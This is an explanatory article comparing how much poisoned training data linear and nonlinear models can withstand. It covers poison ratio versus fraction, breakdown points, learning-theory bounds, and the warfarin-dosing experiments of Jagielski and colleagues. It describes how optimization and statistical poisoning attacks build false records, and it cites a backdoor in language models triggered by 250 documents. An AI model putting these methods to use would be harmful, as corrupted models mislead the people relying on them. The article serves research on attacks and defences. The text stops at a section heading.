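# How many poisoned training points an attacker needs: linear and nonlinear models compared

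## What a poison percentage measures

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them makes errors the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when researchers targeted software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms.

Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Studies of linear regression use budgets of up to 20 percent. Studies of more flexible, nonlinear models report harm starting at 2 percent, and for large language models starting at a few hundred documents among millions. These figures can support the conclusion that linear models are far harder to poison only if the percentages measure the same thing and researchers chose them to answer the same question.

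### A model that predicts drug doses

Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow margin of safety. Too high a dose causes bleeding, and too low a dose lets clots form. A research consortium pooled the records of about 5,700 patients so that others could build models to predict the right dose. Each record holds *features* (demographic details, genetic variants, other medicines) and a *label*, the patient's dose. Fifty-nine contributors supplied the data, about 1.7 percent each on average. A dishonest contributor could add invented patients with ordinary features and absurd doses.

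Two groups have attacked models trained on this dataset. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) studied linear regression, and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) added nonlinear models.

A *linear learner* predicts with a weighted sum of the features:

predicted dose = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

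The patient's features are x₁ to x_d, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Least squares picks the values with the smallest *mean squared error* (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predicted and true doses. Ridge regression and LASSO also minimize MSE but add a penalty on large weights. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines use a weighted sum to sort cases into classes, such as "high dose" and "low dose". All of these models apply the same weight to a feature for every patient, so poison that shifts the weight on age shifts predictions across the whole age range.

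A *nonlinear learner*, such as a neural network, can fit curved relations, so its fitted curve can bend towards a cluster of false records and still follow the true ones elsewhere, at least where the two do not contradict each other.

Kernel methods sit between the two. Kernel ridge regression, with the common radial basis function kernel, predicts the dose of a new patient x as a sum over the training patients xᵢ:

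predicted dose = Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Each exponential measures how closely the new patient resembles one training patient, and training sets the coefficients aᵢ. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so it is linear in the transformed features, and much of the mathematics of ridge regression still applies. But the prediction is a curve when plotted against age or body weight. A false record that resembles no real patient has a similarity close to zero with all of them, so it hardly changes their predictions, whereas in ordinary linear regression a record with extreme features can have an unusually large effect on the fit. Müller and colleagues count kernel ridge regression among the nonlinear models, which makes sense when the question is about the original features.

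### What the attacker wants

An *overall-damage attack* raises the error for patients in general. Jagielski and colleagues call this an availability attack, and others call it "indiscriminate". A *targeted attack* gives one chosen patient, or a small group, the wrong dose and leaves everyone else's predictions unchanged. In a *backdoor attack*, the model doses normally unless a record contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*, such as an odd code in the field for other medicines. NIST classifies both targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity violations.

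An attack's name doesn't always show what type of attack it is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) calls its main experiment a "denial-of-service" attack, a term that elsewhere means damage to a model's overall performance. The attack was actually a backdoor, because the language models wrote gibberish only after a trigger phrase.

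The share of training data an attacker must poison depends heavily on the goal. To damage predictions generally, the poison has to counteract the clean data nearly everywhere. If no clean record contains a backdoor's trigger, no clean data counteracts the poison there. Targeted and backdoor attacks generally need a smaller share of the data than availability attacks, according to *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024). In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) say they poisoned a larger fraction of their language models' training text than backdoor researchers do because they wanted to measure general degradation.

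### Count, ratio and fraction

Suppose the training set has n clean records and the attacker adds p poisoned ones. The *poison count* is p. The *poison ratio* is p/n, poisoned records divided by clean ones. The *poison fraction* is p/(n + p), poisoned records divided by all records. Writing α for the ratio and f for the fraction,

f = α/(1 + α) and α = f/(1 − f).

"20 percent poison" in a paper may mean either. The table converts between the two and shows how many false patients each reading implies for 1,000 real ones.

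| Stated percentage | If it is a fraction, the ratio is | If it is a ratio, the fraction is | Poison count per 1,000 clean records (fraction / ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.04% | 1.96% | 20 / 20 |
| 4% | 4.17% | 3.85% | 42 / 40 |
| 10% | 11.11% | 9.09% | 111 / 100 |
| 20% | 25.00% | 16.67% | 250 / 200 |

The difference between a ratio of poisoned to clean records and a fraction of the whole training set is negligible at 2 percent, but at 20 percent the fraction allows the attacker a quarter more poisoned records. Only the ratio can exceed 100 percent, which happens when poisoned records outnumber clean ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, state their budgets as ratios and mention earlier attacks that needed more than 100 percent to lower accuracy noticeably.

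Papers sometimes mix the ratio of poisoned to clean points with the poisoned fraction of the training set, even within a page. Jagielski and colleagues define α as p/n, where p is the number of poisoned points and n the number of clean ones. They define the poisoning rate as the fraction of the training set the attacker controls, but print its formula as n/N, where N = n + p. This is a misprint for p/N. With 1,000 clean and 250 poisoned records, n/N gives the clean share, 80 percent, while p/N gives the intended 20 percent. The misprint is harmless once noticed, but a less visible slip affects the guarantee for their defence, TRIM, which discards the records that fit worst. The guarantee limits the error to 1 + α/(1 − α) times the clean value, which they evaluate as 1.25 for α up to 20 percent. Because α is the ratio, a poison fraction of 20 percent corresponds to an α of 25 percent, which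 raises the factor to 1.33.

Müller and colleagues call their budget ε a fraction, but their version of TRIM keeps n/(1 + ε) records from a poisoned set of n. That number is correct if ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean records. If ε is the fraction of the whole set that is poisoned, the correct number is n(1 − ε). At 4 percent, the two formulas differ by fewer than two records in a thousand, so the difference doesn't affect their results.

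For text, the percentage also depends on whether it is calculated from documents or from *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that language models read. Souly and colleagues express 250 poisoned documents as 0.00016 percent of their largest model's training tokens. The percentage of documents would generally be different, because a poisoned document may be longer or shorter than a typical clean one.

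### What else has to be fixed

Even a correctly stated poison fraction determines only part of the attacker's power. The *permitted range*, the limits within which a poisoned record's features and label must lie, can matter more. Suppose a dosing model predicts the average training dose for everybody. If the clean average is m and a fraction f of the training records are poisoned with the label M, the prediction moves by f(M − m). If m is 30 milligrams a week and a data check rejects anything above 100, poisoning 2 percent of the records raises the prediction by at most 1.4 milligrams, and poisoning 20 percent raises it by at most 14. If the limit is 1,000 milligrams instead, poisoning 2 percent can raise the prediction by 19.4 milligrams, more than poisoning 20 percent could under the tighter limit.

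Jagielski and colleagues scaled all features and doses to between 0 and 1 and kept the poison within those limits. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved for idealised data that linear classifiers can resist poisoning when the set of permitted poison points is small and the classes are compact and far apart. Two datasets poisoned at the same fraction may therefore not be equally vulnerable, because their clean data differ. NIST notes that "clean-label" backdoor attacks, in which the attacker cannot choose the labels, typically need more poisoned samples.

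What the attacker knows also matters. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the training data and the learning method, and can compute which false records do the most harm. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks some of this knowledge, but definitions vary. Jagielski and colleagues' black-box attacker still knows the learning algorithm, while Müller and colleagues' does not even know what kind of regressor is in use. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) retested several attacks on image classifiers. Three of them succeeded in 69 to 92 percent of trials under roughly their original conditions, but in fewer than 20 percent when the victim's network had a different architecture from the one used to craft the poison.

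Adding records also gives an attacker less power than altering them. An attacker who adds 250 false patients to 1,000 real ones poisons 20 percent of the data and leaves all the real records intact. An attacker who overwrites 200 of the 1,000 also poisons 20 percent, but destroys 200 real records. Some attacks slightly change every example in the training set. Their nominal 100 percent is not comparable to 20 percent of freely invented records. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses the term "availability attack" only for this kind of method and treats indiscriminate poisoning as a separate category.

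The same percentage of poison can have different effects in datasets of different sizes, even though a percentage is meant to adjust for size. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poison at 1 percent and varied the number of training images, success rates changed, with no consistent trend across attacks. They concluded that the percentage is "not a useful metric for comparisons", though their experiments concerned targeted and backdoor attacks. In the averaging model above, the shift depends only on f and the permitted range, so 20 false patients in 1,000 do the same damage as 2,000 in 100,000. A fraction is probably a reasonable unit for some kinds of overall damage but a poor one for backdoors, where Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned points mattered more.

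### The same damage in different units

Finally, an attack may count as successful if it raises the average error, gets one picture misclassified or makes the model produce gibberish. Even among studies of overall damage, the choice of error measure changes how bad a result looks. The natural baseline is the *clean error*, the error that a model trained without poison makes on untouched test data.

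Averaged over 26 datasets, most of the models tested by Müller and colleagues had a clean MSE of about 0.003 on the scale from 0 to 1, and 4 percent poison roughly doubled it. This change can look trivial as an absolute increase of 0.003 or serious as a doubling. Taking the square root of the MSE gives an error in the units of the prediction, which grew from about 5.5 percent of the range to about 7.7 percent, an increase of about 40 percent. Squaring inflates large multiples most. The highest multiple that Jagielski and colleagues obtained, 155.7 times the clean MSE, corresponds to typical errors about 12.5 times as large.

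Reporting damage as a multiple of the clean MSE also makes attacks on accurate models look stronger. An increase of 0.02 multiplies a clean MSE of 0.001 by 21, but only doubles a clean MSE of 0.02.

Müller and colleagues reported the effect of 2 percent poison on warfarin dosing in several ways. In the abstract, the MSE rises "to 150 percent", which means by half but is easy to misread as two and a half times. In the body of the paper, the median *absolute* error, averaged over patients without squaring, rises from 8.49 to 11.07, or about 30 percent. The paper also reports that 21 percent fewer patients receive an acceptable dose, defined as one within 20 percent of the correct dose. This measure is the closest to lost accuracy in a classifier, and the one a doctor would care about. It ranks the models differently from absolute error. A neural network's absolute error grew by 23 percent and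 a support vector regressor's by 15, but the network lost 11 percent of its acceptable doses and the regressor 14. The rankings can differ because an average error can hide how many patients cross the 20 percent limit, and a count of acceptable doses ignores how far past it they go.

### Tested, sufficient and necessary amounts

A reported poison percentage can be the largest fraction that a study tested, the smallest fraction at which it observed harm, or the smallest fraction at which an optimal attack could cause harm. Much of the apparent contrast between linear and nonlinear models comes from confusing these three quantities.

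The 20 percent figure in work on linear regression is the highest poisoning rate tested. Jagielski and colleagues varied the rate from 4 to 20 percent in steps of 4. They stopped there because an attacker can realistically control only a small part of the data, and because learning an accurate model from more heavily poisoned data may be impossible. Poisoning caused harm at much lower rates. At 8 percent, the predicted dose changed by 75 percent for half of the warfarin patients.

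The 2 percent from Müller and colleagues is the smallest poison percentage they found harmful, but it was also the lowest nonzero percentage they tested, so less might have sufficed. The figure is not specific to nonlinear models, since the same 2 percent raised the absolute error of LASSO, a linear learner, by 32 percent. Comparing 20 percent for linear models with 2 percent for nonlinear ones means comparing the highest percentage tested in one experiment with the lowest nonzero percentage tested in another.

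The smallest amount of poison that the best possible attack needs is harder to determine. An experiment that succeeds at 2 percent shows that the minimum in that setting is at most 2 percent, but a failed experiment shows only that the attack it used was too weak. Souly and colleagues saw no successful backdoor with 100 documents and reliable ones with 250, so their method needed somewhere between the two, though a better method might need fewer. Ruling out every attack below some amount requires a proof. Suya and colleagues approach this by defining the optimal attack as the one that causes the highest possible error with a given amount of poison. Lu and colleagues instead choose a particular corrupted model and compute a threshold ratio below which no poison can make training produce it. For least squares with no limits on the poisoned points, they find no such threshold, because any ratio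 above zero is enough. Where a threshold does exist, it applies only to the chosen model, and a different model that is just as harmful may take less poison to produce.

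## What proofs say about the smallest fraction that can ruin a model

For a very simple model, a few lines of algebra are enough to find the most harmful attack, and therefore the smallest fraction of poisoned points that can do a given amount of damage. For larger models, the proofs cover narrower questions, and the results depend on what the poisoned points are allowed to look like.

### A line with one weight

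Take a model that predicts y = wx, a line through the origin with slope w. It has n clean training points, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and y equal to x plus a little random noise that averages zero. Least squares picks the slope that minimizes the sum of (yᵢ − wxᵢ)². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ²

The average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and because y is close to x, the average of xy is about 1/3 too. Both sums are therefore about n/3, and the clean slope is about 1.

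An attacker now adds p points at (1, 0). Each of them adds 1 × 0 = 0 to the upper sum and 1² = 1 to the lower one, so

w = (n/3) / (n/3 + p) = 1 / (1 + 3p/n)

When 2 percent of the training points are poisoned, the ratio p/n is 0.0204 and the slope falls to 0.94. When 20 percent are poisoned, the ratio is 0.25 and the slope falls to 0.57.

On clean test data, the wrong slope shifts each prediction by (1 − w)x. The average square of this shift, (1 − w)²/3, adds to the MSE from noise. The added MSE is about 0.0011 at 2 percent poison and 0.061 at 20 percent. If the clean MSE is 0.003, roughly what Müller and colleagues measured for most of their models, 2 percent poison raises the error by 37 percent, and 20 percent poison raises it to about 21 times the clean value. Increasing the poisoned fraction tenfold makes the added MSE 55 times as large, because for small amounts of poison the added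 MSE grows with the square of the ratio.

If both coordinates must stay between 0 and 1, no placement of the poison does more harm than (1, 0), at least while clean points outnumber poisoned ones. The formula therefore also gives the minimum poison fraction needed to do a given amount of harm. For example, an attacker restricted to this range needs a poison fraction of about 3.4 percent to double a clean MSE of 0.003.

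Suppose a nonlinear learner cuts the range of x into ten equal intervals and predicts the average label in each. The same poisoned points, all at (1, 0), fall into the last interval, where only n/10 clean points counteract them. The prediction there drops from 0.95 to 0.95/(1 + 10p/n), and the other nine predictions don't change. At 2 percent poison, the added MSE is 0.0026, more than twice the figure for the line. At 20 percent it is 0.046, about a quarter less than for the line, and splitting the poison between the two ends of the range raises it only to 0.056. In this example, a small amount of poison damages the more flexible model more than the line, but a large amount damages it less. The figures would change with a different number of intervals.

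The permitted range matters more than any of this. If the attacker may place a point anywhere, one point at (10, 0) among 100 clean ones adds nothing to the upper sum, which is 33.3, and 100 to the lower one:

w = 33.3 / (33.3 + 100) = 0.25

The poison fraction is 1 percent, and the added MSE is 0.19, three times what 20 percent achieved within the permitted range.

### The breakdown point

In statistics, the standard measure of how well a method tolerates bad data is the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace with arbitrary values to move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) illustrates it with the mean and median of n numbers. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, because replacing a single number can move it any distance, while the median has a breakdown point of about one half.

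Least squares also has a breakdown point of 1/n, the lowest possible value, as *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) notes. As the dataset grows, 1/n tends to zero, so in the limit no positive fraction is safe. One bad point can still ruin the fit on a larger dataset, but it has to be more extreme.

Minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones doesn't help, even though the same change turns the mean into the robust median. For the line with one weight, the slope with the smallest total absolute error is a median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ, with each point weighted by its x. A hundred clean points have a total weight of about 50, so one poisoned point at (51, 0) outweighs them all and pulls the slope to zero. This low breakdown point comes entirely from unbounded features. If x can't exceed 1, each poisoned point weighs at most 1, and the attacker needs more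 than 50 of them, a third of the whole training set. With fewer, and with clean points exactly on the line, the slope doesn't move at all.

*Least trimmed squares* withstands far more. It fits the line to the h points with the smallest squared errors and ignores the rest, as does TRIM, the defence by Jagielski and colleagues. *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (2025) contrasts its breakdown point of 50 percent with the 0 percent of ordinary least squares. For n points and d weights, the best choice of h gives a breakdown point of exactly (⌊(n − d)/2⌋ + 1)/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. No method can do better if it is *regression equivariant*, meaning that adding a fixed linear function of the features to every label shifts the fitted weights by that function's coefficients. The ceiling is near one half because bad points that outnumber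 clean ones can form a line of their own, and nothing in the data marks that line as false.

The number of points the method keeps, h, determines how many poisoned points it can withstand. *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013) proves this for a version that adds the LASSO penalty on large weights. If an attacker replaces at most n − h of the n points, at least h clean ones remain. Some fit with moderate weights then has a moderate total loss, and the method won't choose a fit with enormous weights because its penalty alone would be higher. If the attacker replaces n − h + 1 points, the method must keep at least one of them. With 100 points and h = 75, the method survives 25 replacements and can fail at 26.

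The breakdown point measures only unlimited damage. In the one-weight example with poison confined to the range from 0 to 1, the slope never goes below zero. The model therefore never breaks down, even though 20 percent poison multiplies its error by 21. A trimmed estimator may shift noticeably well before it breaks down. The measure is also poorly suited to classifiers, because their error cannot exceed 100 percent.

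### A limit for every classifier

Learning theorists have a bound that does apply to classifiers. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that an adversary gets to replace each training example with probability η. The adversary knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. On average, then, η is the poison fraction. The theorem states that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if

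η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof that uses only two kinds of case. Suppose that 10 percent of patients carry a genetic variant and a model has to predict whether each patient needs a high or low dose. Everyone without the variant needs a low dose. Carriers either all need a high dose or all need a low one, and the model has to learn which. Among 1,000 correctly labeled records, 100 belong to carriers. The attacker adds 100 invented carriers with the opposite label, so the training set contains 100 carriers marked "high" and 100 marked "low". It would look the same if the other rule were true and the attacker again added 100 carriers with the wrong label. A learner that picks the wrong rule misjudges 10 percent of patients. The poison fraction is 100/1,100, or 9.1 percent, which matches the formula's 0.1/1.1. Collecting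 more records doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

Solving the formula for ε shows that an adversary who controls a fraction f of the training data can force an error of f/(1 − f), which is the poison ratio. This error is 2.04 percent when f is 2 percent and 25 percent when f is 20 percent.

Kearns and Li's bound holds for any amount of computation, any number of examples and any type of model, so it is the same for a linear classifier and a neural network. The set of possible rules only has to include some that agree on certain inputs and disagree on others. The assumption about the data is more demanding, because the examples on which those rules disagree must make up a specific fraction of the data. A real dataset may have no such group of examples, and the limits that Suya and colleagues derived for linear classifiers do depend on the dataset.

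Diochnos uses "noise" only when chance decides which examples the adversary may change, and "poisoning" when an attacker with a budget picks the examples. The poisoning attacker has at least as much freedom, so if no learner can withstand a given amount of noise, none can withstand the same amount of poisoning.

The adversary does harm more through its choice of examples than through their number. Suppose that labels flip at random with probability η. A rule with true error R then disagrees with the training labels at a rate of η + R(1 − 2η). With 20 percent random flips, a perfect rule disagrees with 20 percent of the labels and a rule with 10 percent error disagrees with 26 percent. Given enough data, the better rule disagrees with fewer labels for any η below one half. In the dosing example, 9.1 percent of the records was already too much when the adversary chose them.

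Kearns and Li also prove that, with a large enough sample, a rule that nearly minimizes disagreements with the training data has an error below ε as long as the poisoned fraction η is below ε/4. At 2 percent poison, this guarantees an error of at most about 8 percent. At 20 percent poison, the bound rises to about 80 percent, which is too high to be useful.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may require an exhaustive search, and the guarantees for fast algorithms are much weaker. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the general result that if a fast learner needs m examples when the data are clean, a modified version can handle a malicious noise rate of the order of log m/m, or of ε if that is smaller. For m = 10,000, log m/m is 0.09 percent, or about nine bad examples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning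 Theory* (2025) gives the same order of magnitude. Theorists can guarantee these small amounts for an arbitrary fast learner, but that doesn't mean a tenth bad example would ruin one.

The Kearns–Li bound depends on the attacker's power to mislabel. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can add any number of examples, all correctly labelled. If the learner can represent the true rule and always picks a rule that fits all its data, the attacker cannot raise the overall error much. The chosen rule still fits every original example, and with enough original examples, any such rule is accurate.

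Requiring the poison to be correctly labeled protects the average prediction, but an attacker can still cause errors on chosen points. Blum and colleagues describe a learner that labels numbers between 0 and 1 and always marks the longest interval containing no negative example as positive. In their example, every number is actually negative. To get a particular number misclassified, the attacker adds correctly labeled negative examples everywhere except in the gap around it, until that gap is the longest.

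### Steering a model to chosen parameters

The threshold ratio that Lu and colleagues compute for a chosen corrupted model rests on the *gradient*, which records how fast the loss on a training point changes as each weight changes. For least squares and logistic regression, training ends at weights where the gradients of all the training points average to zero. Corrupted weights are therefore reachable only if the poison's gradient cancels the clean one:

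(1 − f) × (average clean gradient) + f × (average poison gradient) = 0

For training to settle at the attacker's chosen weights, the poisoned points' average gradient there must point opposite to the clean points' average gradient and be (1 − f)/f times as large, where f is the fraction of training points that are poisoned. That factor is 49 when f is 2 percent and 4 when f is 20 percent. Whether the attacker can reach the chosen weights therefore depends on how large a gradient one poisoned point can have.

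For least squares on the line with one weight, the gradient at a point (x, y) is (wx − y)x. At the slope of 0.25 calculated above, the clean points have an average gradient of (0.25 − 1)/3 = −0.25, and the single poisoned point at (10, 0) has a gradient of (2.5 − 0) × 10 = 25. The poisoned point's gradient therefore cancels the gradients of 100 clean points, and training ends at that slope.

The same attack works on sets larger than 100 points. With a million clean points, an attacker can turn the slope from 1 to −1 by adding one point whose gradient at w = −1 is about 667,000, such as (1,000, −1,667). This is why Lu and colleagues find no threshold for least squares with unbounded points, even when training adds a penalty on large weights. Their result is stronger than a breakdown point of zero, because the attacker chooses the model's final weights.

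If x and y must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker again needs a minimum fraction of poisoned points. The largest gradient a poisoned point can have at a positive slope w is w, at (1, 0). To cancel the clean gradient (w − 1)/3, the attacker therefore needs a ratio of poisoned to clean points of at least (1 − w)/(3w). Halving the slope requires one poisoned point for every three clean ones, or 25 percent of the training set.

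Logistic regression has a threshold even without a permitted range. Its loss depends on the *margin* m, which is positive when the model classifies a point correctly and grows with the model's confidence. Suppose the attacker wants weights that misclassify much of the clean data. At those weights, the clean points favour smaller weights, since confident mistakes are costly. The poison has to favour larger ones, so it must contain points that the corrupted model classifies correctly. Each of these has a pull of

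m / (1 + eᵐ)

This expression never exceeds 0.278, which it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. Moving the point further out makes the pull weaker, because the loss on a point that the model already classifies with confidence is almost zero. At a margin of 10 the pull is below 0.0005. If S is the average pull of the clean data towards smaller weights, the attacker needs a poison ratio of at least

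τ = S / 0.278

For S = 0.1, the threshold is a ratio of 36 percent, or a fraction of 26 percent. Below it, no set of poisoned points can produce the chosen weights. If S is negative, the clean data already favour larger weights and there is no threshold.

Least squares and logistic regression are both linear learners, but only logistic regression has a threshold, because the two losses have different shapes. With squared error, the gradient from a point keeps growing as the point moves farther away, while the logistic loss limits the pull in the direction the attacker needs. Lu and colleagues find similar thresholds for other common classification losses, including the one used in support vector machines.

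Their conditions also apply to kernel methods if the transformed features replace the original ones. With the radial basis function kernel, no similarity exceeds 1, so a poisoned record cannot have extreme transformed features, though it can still have an extreme label if labels are unrestricted.

### Testing the threshold

Lu and colleagues tested the theory with an attack they call Gradient Canceling. It starts from randomly chosen clean examples, keeps their labels, and repeatedly adjusts their features until their combined gradient comes as close as possible to cancelling the gradient of the clean data. The researchers then retrained the model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

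On small problems, the results match the theory closely. With least squares on two-dimensional data, the attack produced the chosen line at every poison ratio tested, and at lower ratios the poisoned points lay further from the clean ones. With logistic regression on 200 points, it cut accuracy from 100 percent to zero only once the ratio reached the threshold. In an example with three clean points and a threshold of 0.67, the attack failed at a ratio of 0.52 at every step size tested. Shrinking the target weights by a factor of 1.1 lowered the threshold to 0.51, and the attack then succeeded immediately.

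The larger tests used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and TinyImageNet, which has many more classes. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNets, deep networks with shortcuts between layers. The researchers' targets were trained models whose parameters they had corrupted directly. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when they tried to reproduce each target by poisoning. The percentages in the last four headings are poison ratios.

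| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Loss in the target | Threshold τ | Loss at 3% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 100% | Loss at τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
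| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At the threshold, poisoning did nearly as much damage as the direct corruption, but much of the damage appeared at far lower ratios. At 3 percent, a small part of any threshold in the table, ResNet-18 already lost almost 14 points and logistic regression lost 23. Poisoning at that ratio didn't produce the target model, but it still produced a bad one. The linear model lost the most, though this is weak evidence about linearity, because the researchers gave it a much more damaging target than the others.

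The thresholds in the table are also not strict limits. The researchers calculated them with the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. The formula they proved for many classes gives values about four times lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and eleven times lower for TinyImageNet. One of their own tests used weights from an older attack that had damaged logistic regression on MNIST with as many poisoned images as clean ones, a ratio of 1. The two-class formula gives a threshold of 2.33 for those weights, which would make them unreachable at that ratio. The proven formula gives about 0.6, which is consistent with the result.

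Most of these attacks also used feature values outside the range of the clean images. With one poisoned image for every ten clean ones, clipping the poisoned images to that range reduced the accuracy loss from 63.83 points to 26.77 for logistic regression and from 20.10 to 12.50 for the convolutional network. Even with as many poisoned images as clean ones, the clipped attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 28.99 points, less than half the loss from the unclipped attack with a tenth as many poisoned images.

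### From chosen parameters to harm

The threshold for reaching particular weights can be far higher than the amount of poison needed to cause the same errors. A classifier's decisions depend only on the sign of its weighted sum, so halving all the weights changes its confidence and the threshold but none of its decisions. In the example with three clean points, the target weights with a threshold of 0.67 are exactly twice the weights that training finds on the clean data alone. Reaching them takes two poisoned points for every three clean ones, even though the clean-data weights already classify all three points the same way.

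The same effect appears with real images. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights for logistic regression on MNIST, the threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage at a poison ratio of 3 percent rose from 23 points to 44. Halving the weights did not change the target's accuracy.

Finding the least poison that lowers a classifier's accuracy by, say, 20 points would require computing the threshold for every set of weights that is at least that bad and taking the lowest. The definition of reachability allows this, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation may be infeasible. Their thresholds also apply only to attacks that aim for particular target weights, and many poisoning methods have no such target. For a backdoor, which must preserve the model's ordinary accuracy, a single poisoned point is provably enough in some cases.

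The theory is weaker still for neural networks. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so the cancellation condition applies to it. If no poison can cancel the last layer's clean gradient, the attacker cannot produce the chosen network, and this part of the proof is as firm as it is for a linear model. But the same poison must also cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, which the threshold ignores, so the attacker may need more poison than the threshold indicates. Even complete cancellation guarantees only that training would stay at the chosen parameters if it arrived there. A network's loss usually has many such points, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how it proceeds.

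## Experiments on linear regression with up to 20 percent poison

Proofs about linear regression deal either with an attacker with unlimited freedom or with data much simpler than a hospital's. Researchers have to construct false records, retrain the model and measure its error to find out what a limited amount of poison does to a model with a hundred or more features. Jagielski and colleagues did this in 2018 for four linear methods: least squares, ridge, LASSO and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and LASSO penalties. The 20 percent figure in work on linear regression comes from their study. Two studies from 2020 reused its attack, some of its datasets and its limit on the attacker.

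### The data and the number of false records

Besides the warfarin doses, Jagielski and colleagues used house prices and the interest rates on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. They turned each categorical variable, such as a house's neighbourhood, into a set of yes-or-no features, which brought the total to 167 features for warfarin, 89 for loans and 275 for houses. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and split them equally into training, validation and test sets.

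The figure of 1,400 must be the count before this split, though the paper doesn't specify this. The house dataset has only 1,460 records, so 1,400 training records would leave just 60 for validation and testing together. Splitting the 1,400 leaves about 467 clean training records. A poison fraction of 20 percent then means about 117 false records. (It would be 93 if 20 percent were the ratio of false to clean records.) At 4 percent, the lowest rate tested, the attacker adds only 19.

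The house-price model fits 275 weights to 467 houses, fewer than two houses per weight. A few dozen false records can therefore probably disturb the fit more than they would disturb a line with one weight.

### How the attack chooses its points

The optimization attack searches for the false records that cause the largest error after the victim has trained on them. The problem has two levels:

choose the poison P that maximizes the error of w on clean data,
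where w = the weights that training finds on the clean data plus P

The attacker first copies random training records and changes their labels. With labels scaled from 0 to 1, *inverse flipping* replaces a label y with 1 − y, and *boundary flipping* rounds that result to 0 or 1. A dose of 0.3 becomes 0.7 with the first method and 1 with the second. The attacker trains the model on the original and false records, picks one false record, and calculates how a small change to it would alter the trained weights and therefore the error. The attacker then changes the record in the direction that raises the error most, keeps its values between 0 and 1, retrains the model, and goes on to the next record. The search stops when the error no longer grows noticeably.

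The difficult step for an attacker is predicting how changing one record will change the trained weights. For linear regression, a formula gives the answer, because training ends where the gradients of all the points sum to zero. For a neural network, the attacker has to approximate the answer. Experiments on linear models may therefore come closer to the worst possible attack, which would make linear models look more vulnerable compared with networks.

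Jagielski and colleagues adapted their baseline from an older attack on classifiers, which adjusts the features of a false record but not its label. Their stronger versions start with boundary flipping, adjust the label as well as the features, or measure the error on separate validation data. The best combination differed between datasets. The table shows the MSE of LASSO under some of these attacks.

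| Data | Attack | 12% poison | 16% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Baseline | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| House prices | Baseline with boundary flipping | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| House prices | Strongest | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| Loans | Baseline | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Loans | Strongest | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

On house prices, the choice of attack mattered more than the amount of poison. With about 64 false records (12 percent poison), the strongest attack caused almost seven times as much error as the baseline attack did with 117.

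The *statistical attack* is much faster. In the optimized attacks, the most harmful points tended to lie near the corners of the permitted range, as the point (1, 0) does for the line with one weight, so the statistical attack places its points at the corners from the start. It draws false records from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the training data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and gives each record whichever extreme label is further from the model's prediction. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm or the individual training records. On house prices, generating the points took about a tenth of a second, against 337 seconds for the optimization attack on ridge regression and 408 on LASSO. The statistical attack usually did less damage, but it beat the optimization attack by 11 percent on LASSO with the loan data. Müller and colleagues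 later found that it fails against nonlinear models.

The optimization attack doesn't depend on having the victim's exact data. When Jagielski and colleagues built the poison from a substitute dataset, the resulting MSE on the warfarin and loan datasets was between 0.93 and 1.3 times the original attack's, across both kinds of attack. The ratio varied more on house prices, from 0.48 for ridge regression to 1.78 for LASSO.

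### How much damage the poison did

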